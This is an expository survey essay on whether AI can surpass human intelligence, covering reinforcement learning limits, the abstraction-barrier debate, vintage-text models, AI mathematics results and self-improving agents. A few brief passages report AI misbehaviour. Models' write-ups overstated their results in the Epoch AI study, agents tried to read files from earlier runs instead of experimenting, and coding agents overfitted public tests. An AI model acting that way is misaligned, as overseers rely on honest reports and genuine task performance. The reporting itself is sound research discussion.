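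Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, argue that such losses can hide real gains. If a model solves a problem once in eight tries, it is almost certain to solve it within 256. More practice on that problem cannot raise its pass@256, but makes the model's solutions less varied, which can leave it unable to solve other problems. They therefore trained a model only on problems it had failed in all eight tries, and its pass@256 rose above the base model's on hard tests. A refined version of the method raised the number of problems solved in a 30-problem competition from 16 to 19.

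Small gains like this should be interpreted carefully. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand tries on average has a 77% chance of failing all 256 attempts, so a later success may be luck.

Cai and colleagues report larger gains from adding a little teaching. In each of three rounds, they gave the model worked solutions to about 20 problems at or just beyond the edge of its ability, then used reinforcement learning. Across five models, average pass@256 rose by 9.8 percentage points, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. Of 538 cases in which a base model had failed a problem 256 times, the retrained model solved 226. But some of the new ideas presumably came from the teacher, so the method shows that a weak model can catch up but doesn't show that the best model can advance without a better one to learn from.

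Training seems to find new methods on some tasks and only make better use of old ones on others. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025), Park, Kaur and Arora trained models to reach a target number by combining given numbers, and the models then solved larger puzzles with forms of solution they had not seen in training. In *Select and Improve* (2026), models that had learned to reason only forwards or only backwards reached a plateau, while a model that had learned both kept improving by choosing the better direction for each problem. *OMEGA* (2025) reports near-zero accuracy on most mathematics problems that required a new strategy. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) found that training slightly expanded what models with a search tool could do when each search depended on the previous one, but not what they could do on pure reasoning.

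### Why sharpening can still exceed humans

The line between sharpening and new ability is less clear than the debate suggests. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) explains that sharpening can put new problems within reach because errors compound over a long argument. If a model gets each step right 80% of the time, it completes a 50-step argument about once in 70,000 tries. At 95% per step, it succeeds about once in 13. A test that allows 256 tries would almost certainly count this as a newly solvable problem, although the model has only become more reliable at steps it could already do.

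Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even random typing would produce a correct solution given an astronomical number of tries. Saying that an ability is "already in the base model" therefore means little without a stated number of tries.

More importantly, a base model's range differs from the range of human ability. If a base model could prove an open conjecture once in 10,000 tries, training it to succeed every time would count as sharpening, but it would still produce a proof that no person had found. Even if Yue and colleagues' finding holds for every model, it would limit what reinforcement learning adds to pretraining without setting that limit at human level.

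Most of the models in these experiments are also small, with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Leading models start from human data too, as Genewein and colleagues describe, yet some have solved mathematical problems that no person had solved, such as the two Erdős conjectures. So starting from human text does not limit a system to what humans have already worked out, at least in mathematics, where a computer can check the answer.

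### The data wall

Human writing may also run out. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate by Villalobos and colleagues that developers will exhaust the supply of high-quality text later this decade. People do not write fast enough to keep pace with the growth of models. Images, sound and especially video may last longer, but people produce only so much of these too.

This data wall concerns the quantity of human data, whereas the imitation argument concerns its quality. A model could hit the wall either below or above human level. Genewein and colleagues think the wall could slow progress without stopping it, because developers can use computing power to produce more data. Simulated worlds can generate new tasks, and a system can produce data by acting in them and recording what happens. Training on synthetic tasks and carefully selected data has already begun to use as much computing power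 as pretraining, or more.

### Training on a model's own output

The cheapest new data is text that models generate. Genewein and colleagues cite Shumailov and colleagues as evidence that repeatedly training on this text, without selecting which of it to keep, makes models plateau or even get worse.

Suppose, for example, that a word appears in one sentence out of every thousand. If a model writes 1,000 sentences, there is a 37% chance that none of them contains the word. A new model trained only on those sentences would never learn it, and neither would any later model trained the same way. Rare words and ideas disappear this way, while mistakes can pass from one model to the next. Keeping the original human text in the training data prevents the word from disappearing completely.

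Filtering can make the same process improve the model. Suppose a model solves 30% of a set of problems and writes 1,000 solutions, and a checker accepts every correct solution but also 5% of the wrong ones. The accepted set contains 300 correct solutions and 35 wrong ones, so about 90% of it is correct. The model can then train on solutions that are correct far more often than its usual output. If the checker accepted wrong solutions as readily as correct ones, the set would still be only 30% correct.

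Search can improve the examples further. AlphaZero's network suggests promising moves, and the program looks ahead from them to find a better move than the network's first guess. The network then learns to suggest that better move without searching, so the next search starts from better suggestions. Genewein and colleagues expect something similar to work for language models. If a model solves a problem once in 256 tries and a checker identifies the correct solution, the next model can learn to solve it on the first try.

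Both methods run into the Evaluation Problem except in fields such as mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the output. Another model could judge an explanation of why a war began, for example, but if it learned the same misconceptions from the same books, it would accept them. Filtering also cannot select an idea that the model never produces. This would matter if, as the abstraction-barrier hypothesis holds, training on human concepts prevents AI from forming basic new ones.

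## Whether AI can form concepts that humans did not supply

According to the abstraction-barrier hypothesis, a model trained on human concepts might combine them faster and more widely than any person, but it could not find a basic new concept in raw data, as physicists once did with force.

### Lerchner's abstraction barrier

Genewein and colleagues credit the hypothesis to one of their co-authors, Alexander Lerchner of Google DeepMind. In steps, the argument runs roughly like this.

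1. Symbols describe the physical world only because someone has divided the world up and assigned symbols to the parts.
2. Doing this for the first time takes an agent that experiences the world.
3. Current models learn from symbols that people have already assigned.
4. Therefore current models can absorb and recombine human concepts but cannot add basic new ones.

Genewein and colleagues imagine a modern model trained on as much text as usual, but with only pre-Newtonian science in it. They think it highly improbable that the model could reason its way to general relativity, let alone quantum mechanics, because it would lack calculus, universal gravitation and electromagnetism.

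This sets a very high standard. No single person could have got from the science of 1650 to general relativity either. That progress took more than two centuries and many people and experiments. A fairer question is whether the model could take the next step, for example from Kepler's laws of planetary motion to Newton's law of gravity.

Even if the barrier exists, humans are not the upper bound. Genewein and colleagues think it might keep any single AI near human level, but that large groups of fast AI systems could still become an ASI.

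The argument depends mostly on premise 2. Lerchner (2026) defends a similar premise in *The Abstraction Fallacy*, arguing that because physics is continuous, a physical process counts as computation only after an experiencing agent has sorted its states into a finite set of meaningful ones. The paper concludes that a program can simulate consciousness but never have it. Even if that is right, it doesn't show that a program cannot discover anything. A program that simulated a great physicist would still produce new theories, and if intelligence is the ability to achieve goals, producing them counts as intelligence.

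Premise 2 also doesn't support a fresh design. If new concepts require experience, and no program has any, then no program can form them, whether it starts from human text or from foundations. In a milder version of the hypothesis, the limit comes from the training data. Genewein and colleagues suggest that the remedy may be a system that forms abstractions from raw sensor data and tests them by acting in the physical world. This version gives a reason to change how AI learns, although engineers might do so by adding cameras and robots to an existing model.

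### Zahavy's missing jump

*LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026) makes a related argument about scientific discovery, using three kinds of inference that the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce distinguished. Suppose a bakery closes on Mondays. Someone who knows this rule can work out on a Monday that the bakery is closed, which is *deduction*. Someone who has found it closed on ten Mondays can infer the rule by *induction*. Someone who finds it closed on a Thursday and guesses that the baker is ill is using *abduction*, inventing an explanation for something surprising.

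Zahavy thinks language models are good at induction and increasingly good at deduction, but "structurally incapable" of the abduction that produces new axioms. Zahavy's main example is general relativity.

Zahavy argues that induction could not have produced general relativity, because the data gave almost no sign that Newton's theory was wrong. The one known anomaly was Mercury's orbit, which astronomers had tried to explain by proposing an unseen planet, Vulcan. A system that learns by reducing its prediction errors would have had hardly any to reduce. Deduction could not have produced the theory either, because deduction needs axioms to start from.

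In 1907 Einstein imagined a person falling from a roof and realized that the person would feel no gravity. He also pictured a physicist in a closed box that accelerates through empty space. When the physicist lets go of objects, the floor accelerates up to them, so they seem to fall as they would on Earth. Einstein concluded that gravity and acceleration are locally equivalent. In Zahavy's view, this jump from experience to axiom depended on imagined physical sensation, which a model trained on text does not have. Zahavy therefore proposes giving AI a *world model*, a simulator in which it can act and see what happens.

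Zahavy concedes that a modern model given Einstein's physical assumptions could plausibly derive general relativity. It might even avoid the mistake that delayed Einstein and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann by two years, when they rejected nearly correct equations because they wrongly thought the equations conflicted with Newton's in weak gravity. Zahavy also concedes that a model could detect that the constant speed of light contradicts Newton's absolute time.

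That last concession weakens the claim that there was nothing to learn from. A contradiction between two successful theories is also a signal, and by Zahavy's own account, such a conflict led Einstein to look for a new theory of gravity.

The data also showed that an object's inertial mass (how hard it is to accelerate) and its gravitational mass (how strongly gravity pulls it) were equal to about one part in a billion. Newton's theory assumes that they match but doesn't explain why. A system that looked for the shortest description of the data would have some reason to prefer a theory in which they are the same thing.

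Zahavy answers that the simplicity of general relativity is obvious only in hindsight. Curved space makes the theory more complicated before it makes it simpler, so a system that favored short descriptions might propose an extra planet instead. This is a good reason to expect the search to be hard, but it doesn't show that a language model could never complete it.

### What would count against each claim

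| Claim | What would refute it | What would not |
|---|---|---|
| Abstraction barrier, milder version | A model trained only on text from before a basic concept existed arrives at the concept | A new result that uses only existing concepts |
| Abstraction barrier, stronger version | Any program without experience forms a basic new concept from raw data | Success by a system that might be conscious |
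| Zahavy's missing jump | A model trained only on text proposes something like the equivalence of gravity and acceleration, from earlier knowledge and without hints | The same proposal from a model that had practised in a physical simulator, or a derivation from axioms that people supplied |

The stronger version is hard to refute in practice because its defenders could respond to any success by saying that the system must have had experiences after all. AlphaZero is a difficult case for them because it formed chess concepts that grandmasters had not found, and few people think it experiences anything. A defender can reply that people had already turned chess into symbols by giving AlphaZero the board and the rules.

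### The Einstein test

Demis Hassabis has asked whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity on its own, as Einstein did in 1915. This test resembles the pre-Newtonian thought experiment, but the model's training text would be much closer to the theory it had to discover.

Einstein published the equivalence of gravity and acceleration in 1907, so a model with a 1911 cut-off could learn it from its training text. If the model then derived general relativity, it would have done the part that Zahavy already thinks a language model could do. To test whether a model can make the jump to the equivalence itself, researchers would have to train it on text from before Einstein's 1907 article.

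A more formal version of the Einstein test covers any major breakthrough, such as evolution or quantum mechanics. A committee of experts picks the breakthrough without telling the developers which one, and collects the knowledge available just before it. The system trains on that material and then receives the problem that scientists of the time were facing. It can ask for experiments, and a team of human assistants supplies the data if scientists could have done the experiment at the time; otherwise, the system has to design a different one. The system passes if its answer is equivalent to or better than the historical discovery. It could then move on to a second test, in which it gets all of today's knowledge and has to make a new discovery.

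Letting the system request experiments makes this test much fairer than one based on reading alone. Without experiments, a model that failed only because it could not check its guesses would look as if it had no ideas.

### Models trained on old text

*Time Machine Experiments* (2026) reports that telling a modern model to ignore later knowledge does not work reliably, so researchers have begun to train "vintage" models from scratch on old text. Michael Hla trained one with 3.3 billion parameters on text from before 1900, which is early enough to test whether a model can come up with relativity.

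In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a larger model, Talkie, which has 13 billion parameters. They trained it on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) from English books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions published before 1931. Relativity was published before then, so Talkie can't be used to test whether a model could arrive at it independently. Levine and colleagues suggest testing whether such models can arrive at later ideas, such as those in Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computation or the 1942 patent for xerography, but they report no results from such a test.

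The closest test they ran was on programming, which did not exist in 1930. They showed vintage models a few short Python programs and asked for new ones, allowing 100 tries at each problem. The vintage models did far worse than models of the same design trained on the web, though they slowly improved with size. Every correct answer was either a one-line program or a small change to an example. In the most interesting case, the model saw a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places forward in the alphabet, and it wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus sign. This suggests some grasp of how to reverse an operation, but people had long known how to do that.

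A failure by a model like this is weak evidence for the abstraction barrier, because Talkie also does badly at things that people in 1930 could do. Levine and colleagues compared it with a "modern twin" of the same design, trained on web text with the same amount of computation. Talkie scored lower on standard tests, and leaving out questions that would make no sense to someone in 1930 closed only about half the gap. Scanning errors may explain some of the rest. In their experiments, models trained on conventionally scanned text learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions of the same pages. Simple automatic cleaning of the scanned text raised this to 70%.

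More text would help. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens from before 1931, enough to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. But far less text survives from before Newton, so nobody can run the pre-Newtonian thought experiment at the scale that Genewein and colleagues imagine.

### Leaks and hints

A vintage model might also succeed because text written after its cutoff date got into its training data. Old books often come with modern introductions and footnotes, and some documents carry the wrong date. Asked who was president of the United States in 1936, an earlier, smaller version of Talkie named Franklin D. Roosevelt and listed New Deal laws. The 13-billion-parameter version contains information about the United Nations and the division of Germany after the Second World War.

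Levine and colleagues found that the newest text-recognition systems sometimes insert modern facts into old pages, so they used older systems. They also used Anthropic's Claude models to rate Talkie's answers and hold practice conversations with it, which they acknowledge makes its behaviour less authentic.

*A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes a test for leaks that uses 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025. The researchers measured each model's surprise at a description of each event and its year, and also asked it questions about the events. For several vintage models, surprise begins to rise around the cut-off date and reaches a higher level afterwards, as expected if their training data contained little about later events.

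However, a test based on events can miss a leaked idea. For example, a single modern footnote on curved space-time could reveal general relativity without mentioning any event after 1911.

A tester can also give the answer away in the question. Suppose the tester describes an experiment in which light travels at the same speed in every direction, and asks what this implies about time. The tester has already picked one fact out of thousands and pointed to the concept that has to change, which was a large part of the original discovery. The tester can also help by choosing among the model's answers. If a model gives 1,000 answers and one of them says that light comes in packets, a reader who knows modern physics will spot it at once, but a physicist in 1899 would have had no reason to prefer it to the other 999. A fair test has to make the model choose its own best answer.

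### A discovery too recent to have read about

Researchers can run the Einstein test on a large, capable model without any old text by using a discovery made after the model's training data ends. Epoch AI did something like this in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026). It asked models to invent a training method as good as one that people had recently invented and the models had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models' write-ups also overstated their results.

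This is better evidence than anything from the vintage models, because a small model or badly scanned books can't explain the result. But it is still only one method, and the comparison somewhat favours the humans, because a published method that works well is often the best of many attempts across a whole field, while the models had only their own attempts.

Two newer models had been trained on text that described the human method. They did better than the first two but still did not fully solve the task, so at least part of the difficulty was in making the method work, not in thinking of it. The main weakness of this kind of test is that it stops working as soon as developers train the next model on newer text that includes the human method.

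### Hidden rules in invented worlds

Researchers can avoid leaks altogether by inventing what the AI has to discover. Rowstron and Chadha (2026) did this in *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* at ARIA, a British research funding agency. They built five simulated worlds, for chemistry, ecology, genetics, physics, and cause and effect, each with about five rules unlike those on Earth.

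The AI system, called Albert, could learn about a world only by using three to six fictitious instruments. One part of Albert made the first observations. Then a "theorist" proposed several hypotheses, a "director" chose one to test, and a "technician" ran the experiment. This cycle repeated until the director submitted a theory or 24 hours had passed. All these roles used the same language model, so Rowstron and Chadha could compare models by swapping one for another.

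| World | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Cause and effect | All rules but one | All rules |
| Chemistry | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Ecology, genetics, physics | At most 3 of 5 in each | At most 3 of 5 in each |

The last three worlds contained rules that no model found. But scores rose sharply over the six months before the test, and OpenAI has since released stronger models.

The scoring was generous in two ways. Rowstron and Chadha ran each model three times in each world and kept the best result, which can make an unreliable system look better than it is. A model with a 30% chance of finding all the rules in one run would have a 66% chance of doing so at least once in three. There was also no penalty for false rules, so a model that found three rules and made up two others could score the same as one that reported only those three. But a partly correct rule earned nothing.

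In early runs, some agents tried to read files from previous attempts, when these were visible, instead of doing experiments. Rowstron and Chadha then isolated the runs from each other.

The results refute the idea that a language model can only repeat rules it has read about. It is less clear whether the models formed new concepts, because a strange law can use ordinary ones. For example, no physics book contains a law that red objects fall faster than blue ones, but anyone who already has the concepts of colour and speed can state it. The people who designed Albert's worlds presumably described the rules in human concepts too, though they keep the details secret so that future models cannot learn them. A common criticism is that models cannot invent new categories. ARIA says it is not sure whether this is right, and invites ideas for experiments that could settle it.

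### The mathematics of 2026

AI has made its most important discoveries so far in mathematics. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025. Before 2026, the most resolved in a single year was four.

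AI's results don't seem to be mostly counterexamples, which a long search can sometimes find without any new idea. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results and a quarter of the human results of the past decade.

Still, existing ideas are sometimes enough to solve an open problem. According to Quanta Magazine (2026), Thomas Bloom, who keeps the list of Erdős problems, hoped that modern techniques Erdős did not know would solve many of the obscure ones, leaving a core that would "demonstrate the limits of our knowledge". OpenAI estimated that finding the solutions to ten problems took about $2,000 of computation, or $200 each, as thezvi reports in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. The low cost may mean that existing concepts were enough for these problems too, although a new concept could also cost little if a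 machine formed it quickly.

The Riemann hypothesis is a much harder case. This 1859 conjecture limits how far the number of primes up to any given point can differ from a simple estimate. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved it with Claude in November 2026.

According to Alpöge, the proof grew out of an argument that Sergei Stepanov used for a related problem about polynomials. Stepanov's method builds a polynomial with repeated zeros at every solution of an equation. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 zeros, so if each solution accounts for ten of them, there can be at most 100 solutions. But whole numbers have no obvious counterpart to a repeated zero. Alpöge guided the work to a setting where something similar might be possible. Claude then suggested a long chain of *theta lifts*, a known way of turning one highly symmetric function into another, with each lift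 serving as one repetition. For primes up to a million, the chain would have about a thousand lifts.

According to this description, the proof combines an old strategy with an old construction in a way nobody had thought of. Much human discovery also seems to be recombination. Einstein's equations, for example, use a theory of curved spaces that mathematicians had already worked out.

Mathematicians define every new concept in terms of earlier ones, and a proof in Lean has to do so explicitly. Asking whether an idea consists of older parts therefore cannot distinguish a new concept from a combination of old ones. A better sign of a new concept is that other people name it and use it on other problems, which takes time to find out.

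It also requires people to understand the proof. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ran four computer checks on all 175,187 files of the original version and found no errors. Rubinstein is also writing a guide for human readers, with help from several AI systems. The guide's second draft is 265 pages long and surveys the published results that the proof uses. It derives the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality and reduces that inequality to 13 statements, which it does not yet prove in ordinary mathematical language. That part of the argument could still contain an unnoticed concept worth naming.

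Mathematicians have got further with other AI proofs. In a test called First Proof, 30 of them met at Harvard to grade AI solutions to ten difficult problems. According to Johnson, in *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor*, seven of the problems received a passing grade across four AI systems. A proof can pass without containing a new idea. In October 2026, Quanta Magazine reported that experts had worked through an AI proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis, and one mathematician called the implications "staggering".

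These results are evidence against a broad form of the abstraction barrier, the claim that models trained on human work can match that work but not surpass it. They are weaker evidence against the narrower claim about raw data, because mathematicians had already expressed all of these problems in symbols. Zahavy likewise limits the argument about physical simulation to the physical sciences. To refute either claim directly, a model would have to do in physics or biology what Claude did in number theory, starting from measurements that nobody yet knows how to describe.

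## What open-ended intelligence means

In 2026, AI solved mathematical problems that people had posed. Researchers often call an intelligence "open-ended" if it also keeps finding problems of its own. But the term has two quite different meanings. Some philosophers use "open-ended intelligence" to mean the process by which minds and their goals form. Many AI researchers call a system open-ended if its outputs keep surprising an observer who is learning from them.

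### Intelligence before there are goals

In *Open Ended Intelligence*, Weinbaum and Veitas (2015) object that Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence assumes an agent with a clear boundary, an existing environment, and a set of goals. The definition covers solving problems but not how problems arise. Babies, for example, learn to talk although nothing they say at first has a clear meaning. Giving an agent every possible goal would not help, because any action that serves some of those goals defeats others.

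Weinbaum and Veitas therefore count the formative process itself as intelligent. They call it *individuation*, the philosopher Gilbert Simondon's term for the way an individual thing takes shape. In one of their examples, two people argue. Either may change the other's mind, and nobody can predict the outcome from a general rule. Their agreements give the relationship a new structure, which their remaining disagreements can change again. Evolution is a much larger example. It had no goal of producing flight, which became a problem with a solution only once there were animals that flew. Weinbaum and Veitas think evolution deserves the name "general intelligence" more than anything else.

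The paper is right that the Legg-Hutter score takes rewards as given. But it goes too far in claiming that the score excludes environments containing other intelligent agents. The score covers all computable environments, and some of those contain programs that react to what the agent does.

A bigger difficulty is that individuation provides no way to compare minds. By this account even rivers and stars have a limited intelligence, and Weinbaum and Veitas accept that their concept "can never be spoken of clearly". Counting evolution as a greater intelligence than ours, because it produced the human brain and no team of people has, would make the existence claim true only by changing what "intelligence" means.

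### Human level as a waypoint

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel took up the idea for OpenCog Hyperon, a software framework for building AGI. In 1991 he had defined general intelligence as the ability to achieve complex goals in complex environments, which is close to Legg and Hutter's definition. Goertzel, Bogdanov and colleagues (2023) recount in *OpenCog Hyperon* that Weinbaum's doctoral thesis made Goertzel reconsider this definition. He recognised that he habitually redefined or abandoned goals while pursuing them, and came to see goals as things that a self-organising system produces and drops. Hyperon's designers want it to pursue explicit goals and also to develop goals that nobody gave it.

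Goertzel and colleagues call human-level intelligence an "in-some-senses arbitrary waypoint". They see no reason for Hyperon to stop there, because it borrows from the study of human thinking without copying the brain in detail. They also think humans are only "so-so" at achieving complex goals compared with other physical systems that could exist. This states the existence claim clearly but is not evidence for it. The paper describes a design and a plan, and Hyperon has not yet reached human-level intelligence.

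### A definition based on surprise and learning

Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024) define open-endedness formally in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*. An observer watches a system produce a series of artifacts, such as aircraft designs, proofs or successive versions of a chess program, and tries to predict the later ones. ℓ(*t*, *T*) is the observer's error in predicting artifact number *T* after seeing the first *t* artifacts, and E is the average over chance. The system is open-ended for that observer if it meets two conditions.

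- **Novelty:** for every *t* and every *T* > *t*, there is a *T*′ > *T* such that E[ℓ(*t*, *T*′)] > E[ℓ(*t*, *T*)]. Something harder to predict is always still to come.
- **Learnability:** for every *T* and all *t* < *t*′ < *T*, E[ℓ(*t*′, *T*)] < E[ℓ(*t*, *T*)]. Seeing more artifacts makes each later one easier to predict.

The simplest example is an error that equals *T* − *t*, the number of steps the observer is looking ahead.

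| Artifacts seen | Error on the 4th | Error on the 5th | Error on the 6th |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The errors rise along each row, which is novelty, and fall down each column, which is learnability.

Television noise is not open-ended, because it does not stay novel. An observer who watches random dots for long enough learns how often each brightness occurs, and after that no frame is harder to predict than any other. If someone keeps switching the set to new channels, each with a different, arbitrary kind of noise, the system stays novel but is not learnable, because the earlier channels don't help the observer predict the next one.

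AlphaGo counts as open-ended for expert players if the artifacts are its successive versions during training. Experts find its moves surprising and can improve by studying them, but later versions still beat these players. Someone who already knew how to play Go perfectly, and who judged each version by its win rate against perfect play, would find none of the versions novel.

Evolution is one of the systems that inspired the definition, but it is hard to test against its conditions. Someone who knew only fish would have had trouble predicting elephants, and knowing about early mammals would have helped. However, learnability requires every extra artifact to make every later one easier to predict, and knowing about one more species of beetle probably doesn't help anyone predict whales. Hughes and colleagues admit that this condition is strict and suggest a weaker version, in which more experience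 only rarely makes predictions worse.

**A fixed language model** is not open-ended, for the same reason that television noise is not. If the model learned its training data, an observer who can learn the same data will eventually find nothing new in its output. People cannot memorise that much, so the model can seem open-ended to them for a long time. The argument no longer applies once developers retrain the model on new data, or once the model can try ideas and get outside feedback. The mathematical results of 2026 don't count against the argument, because the systems that produced them had practised with automatic checkers.

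The conditions set no minimum amount of novelty, so a system can satisfy them forever while becoming almost completely predictable. If the observer's error were 1/*t* − 1/*T*, it would rise with *T* and fall with *t*, so the system would count as open-ended. But after 100 artifacts, the observer's error on any later one would be less than 0.01.

The observer also has to choose how to measure errors before seeing the system. *TerraLingua* (2026) describes this as a problem for most definitions of open-endedness, because open-ended systems produce kinds of novelty that nobody can fully anticipate. For example, an observer who had chosen to measure only aircraft speed would not notice the first aircraft that could hover.

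### Whether a superintelligence has to be open-ended

Hughes and colleagues argue that artificial superintelligence (ASI) must be capable of open-ended invention, because human societies gain knowledge and technology that way and an ASI would outdo humans at a wide range of tasks. The argument is convincing if it means that an ASI must be able to make discoveries for a long time, but less convincing if it means forever. The DeepMind definition of ASI sets a finite standard, and a system could meet that standard and later stop making discoveries.

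Hughes and colleagues allow for this by calling a system *finitely* open-ended if it meets the conditions up to some time limit. AdA, a DeepMind agent that learned to solve tasks in a simulated 3D world, is an example. It could train on 25 billion task variants, but its new abilities began to level off after about a month.

Hughes and colleagues' argument does not support designing superintelligence from its foundations. They doubt that training ever-larger models on fixed data will be enough, but they propose building open-ended systems on top of models trained on human data. These models have learned something about what people find interesting, which helps narrow an otherwise hopeless search.

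### When the observer is human

Hughes and colleagues imagine a mouse, an aerospace student and a superintelligent alien looking at the same series of aircraft designs. The mouse cannot learn from the designs and the alien is not surprised by them, so the series is open-ended only for the student.

If the observer has to be human, human understanding limits what can count as open-ended. A machine's discoveries could go so far beyond people that seeing more of them no longer helped anyone predict the next one. Under the definition, the machine would then stop being open-ended, although it might be discovering more than ever. Similarly, average Go players reach a point where they can no longer learn how to improve by studying AlphaZero's games.

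Hughes and colleagues reply that their definition allows any observer, including an AI. A superintelligence with a better memory than ours could judge itself open-ended long after people could no longer follow it. A system that learns from its own surprises, as AlphaGo does in self-play, already acts as its own observer. They also suggest that all reasonable observers might eventually agree about which systems are open-ended, if the observers' predictions all came to approximate an ideal form of reasoning from data.

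This reply works because it limits what people can call open-ended without limiting what a machine can discover. But Hughes and colleagues still give human observers priority because, they argue, people can neither use nor supervise what they cannot understand. They want open-ended systems to teach people as they go. That is a sensible aim for designers, but some superintelligences might not do this. The claim in their paper's title is therefore easier to defend if the observer doesn't have to be human. If Deutsch is right that people can understand anything with enough time and memory, human observers are limited only by how fast they can learn.

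### POET, which invents its own obstacle courses

*Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2019) describes an early example of such a system, built at Uber's AI laboratory. POET trains two-legged walkers in a two-dimensional simulation. It starts with one walker on level ground and then repeats three steps.

1. It makes new obstacle courses by randomly changing old ones, for example by widening a gap or raising a stump. It keeps those that are neither too easy nor too hard for the current walkers, and prefers the most unusual.
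2. It trains each walker on its own course.
3. It tries walkers on each other's courses, and replaces a course's walker if another one does better.

POET solved courses that the same training method could not solve when applied to them directly. On five of them, the best direct attempts scored between 13.6 and 39.6, while success required 230. The directly trained walkers learned to stop in front of an obstacle, because falling over carried a 100-point penalty. Raising the difficulty step by step towards a chosen course solved some of the easier courses but fell well short on the hardest. The comparison somewhat favours POET, since Wang and colleagues picked the test courses from those it had already solved.

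Without the swaps in step 3, POET solved none of the courses in the hardest category. In one run with swaps, a walker on level ground had learned to shuffle along without fully standing up. A copy of it moved to a course with small stumps, where it had to stand up and jump. When the copy returned to level ground, it soon walked better than the original, scoring 349 against 309 after the same amount of training.

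But POET can vary only the stumps, gaps, steps and roughness of the ground, so however long it ran, it would never produce a course that required swimming. Hughes and colleagues point out that it must level off once its walkers can cope with every possible terrain.

### From AlphaEvolve to agents that rewrite themselves

Later systems use language models to make changes that are more sensible than random ones. In AlphaEvolve, from Google DeepMind, a person describes the problem, supplies a simple starting program and writes an evaluator that scores programs. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) explains that language models then propose changes to programs from a database, the evaluator scores the results, and the best correct programs return to the database for the next round. The database also keeps some variety so that the search does not settle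 on one approach too early.

*Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025) lists AlphaEvolve's uses in data-centre scheduling, circuit design and faster matrix multiplication, and *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) reports new mathematical constructions. AlphaEvolve improves other programs but does not change its own search method.

The Darwin Gödel Machine does change part of itself. Its name comes from the Gödel machine, a theoretical AI that rewrites its own code whenever it can prove the change is an improvement. Such proofs are almost never possible in practice, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaces them with tests. The system starts with one simple coding agent, a program that uses a language model to write and edit software.

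1. It picks an agent from an archive of all the working agents so far. It favours agents that score well and have few descendants, but any agent can be picked.
2. That agent reads the records of its own test results, proposes a new feature and adds it to its own code.
3. The new agent takes a programming test. It joins the archive if it can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent.

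After 80 rounds, the share of problems solved rose from 20% to 50% on a test called SWE-bench, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on another called Polyglot. Among other things, the agents learned to edit single lines instead of whole files, and to try a problem several times and choose the best attempt. The changes also helped when the researchers switched to another language model. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original agent solved 19% of the SWE-bench tasks and the evolved one solved 59.5%.

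The archive mattered, just as the swaps did for POET. Two versions on the way to the best SWE-bench agent did worse than their parents but led to better ones later. Progress was worse when the researchers kept only the latest agent or always used the original agent to make the changes.

The Darwin Gödel Machine gets better at programming, which is also the skill it needs to improve itself. For other tasks, people had to adapt the system by hand. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, therefore also let the agent rewrite the procedure that produces the changes. The new system learned to predict whether a conference would accept a research paper, and its accuracy rose from 0% to 71%. These figures overstate the gain, since the first agent scored zero only because it gave its answers in the wrong format.

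On a new task, grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems, an improvement procedure that had evolved on other tasks raised accuracy by 62 percentage points in 50 rounds, while the original procedure typically produced no gain. The evolved procedure had learned to keep notes and track which changes worked. This is evidence that a system can get better at improving agents in general. The evidence for acceleration is weaker, because in a run of 200 rounds, starting from evolved agents gave 64% accuracy and starting from scratch gave 61%, a difference that could be due to chance.

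### The evaluator that people still write

People decide what counts as better in all of these systems.

| System | What it changes | What people fix |
|---|---|---|
| POET | Obstacle courses and walkers | Types of obstacle, the walker's body, the reward |
| AlphaEvolve | Programs that solve a given problem | The problem and the evaluator |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Its agents' own code | The language model, the tests, how it picks agents |
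| Hyperagents | The same code and the procedure for improving it | The language model, the tests and, in the main experiments, how it picks agents |

Writing the evaluator can be a large part of the work. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), mathematicians and other experts spent many months finding the constraints and rewards that led AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. This is an example of the Evaluation Problem, which also applies to a system that invents its own tasks, because something must still decide whether the new tasks are worth solving.

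A system can also learn to score well on its evaluator without getting better at the underlying task. Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) studied 121 runs of four systems that work much like AlphaEvolve in *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* When programs improved on the public tests of programming contests, the researchers also scored them on the hidden tests that decide the result. Two of the four systems overfitted on at least 30% of the problems. On one problem, a system lost 1,610 rating points on the hidden tests even though its public score rose.

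### Novelty that leads nowhere

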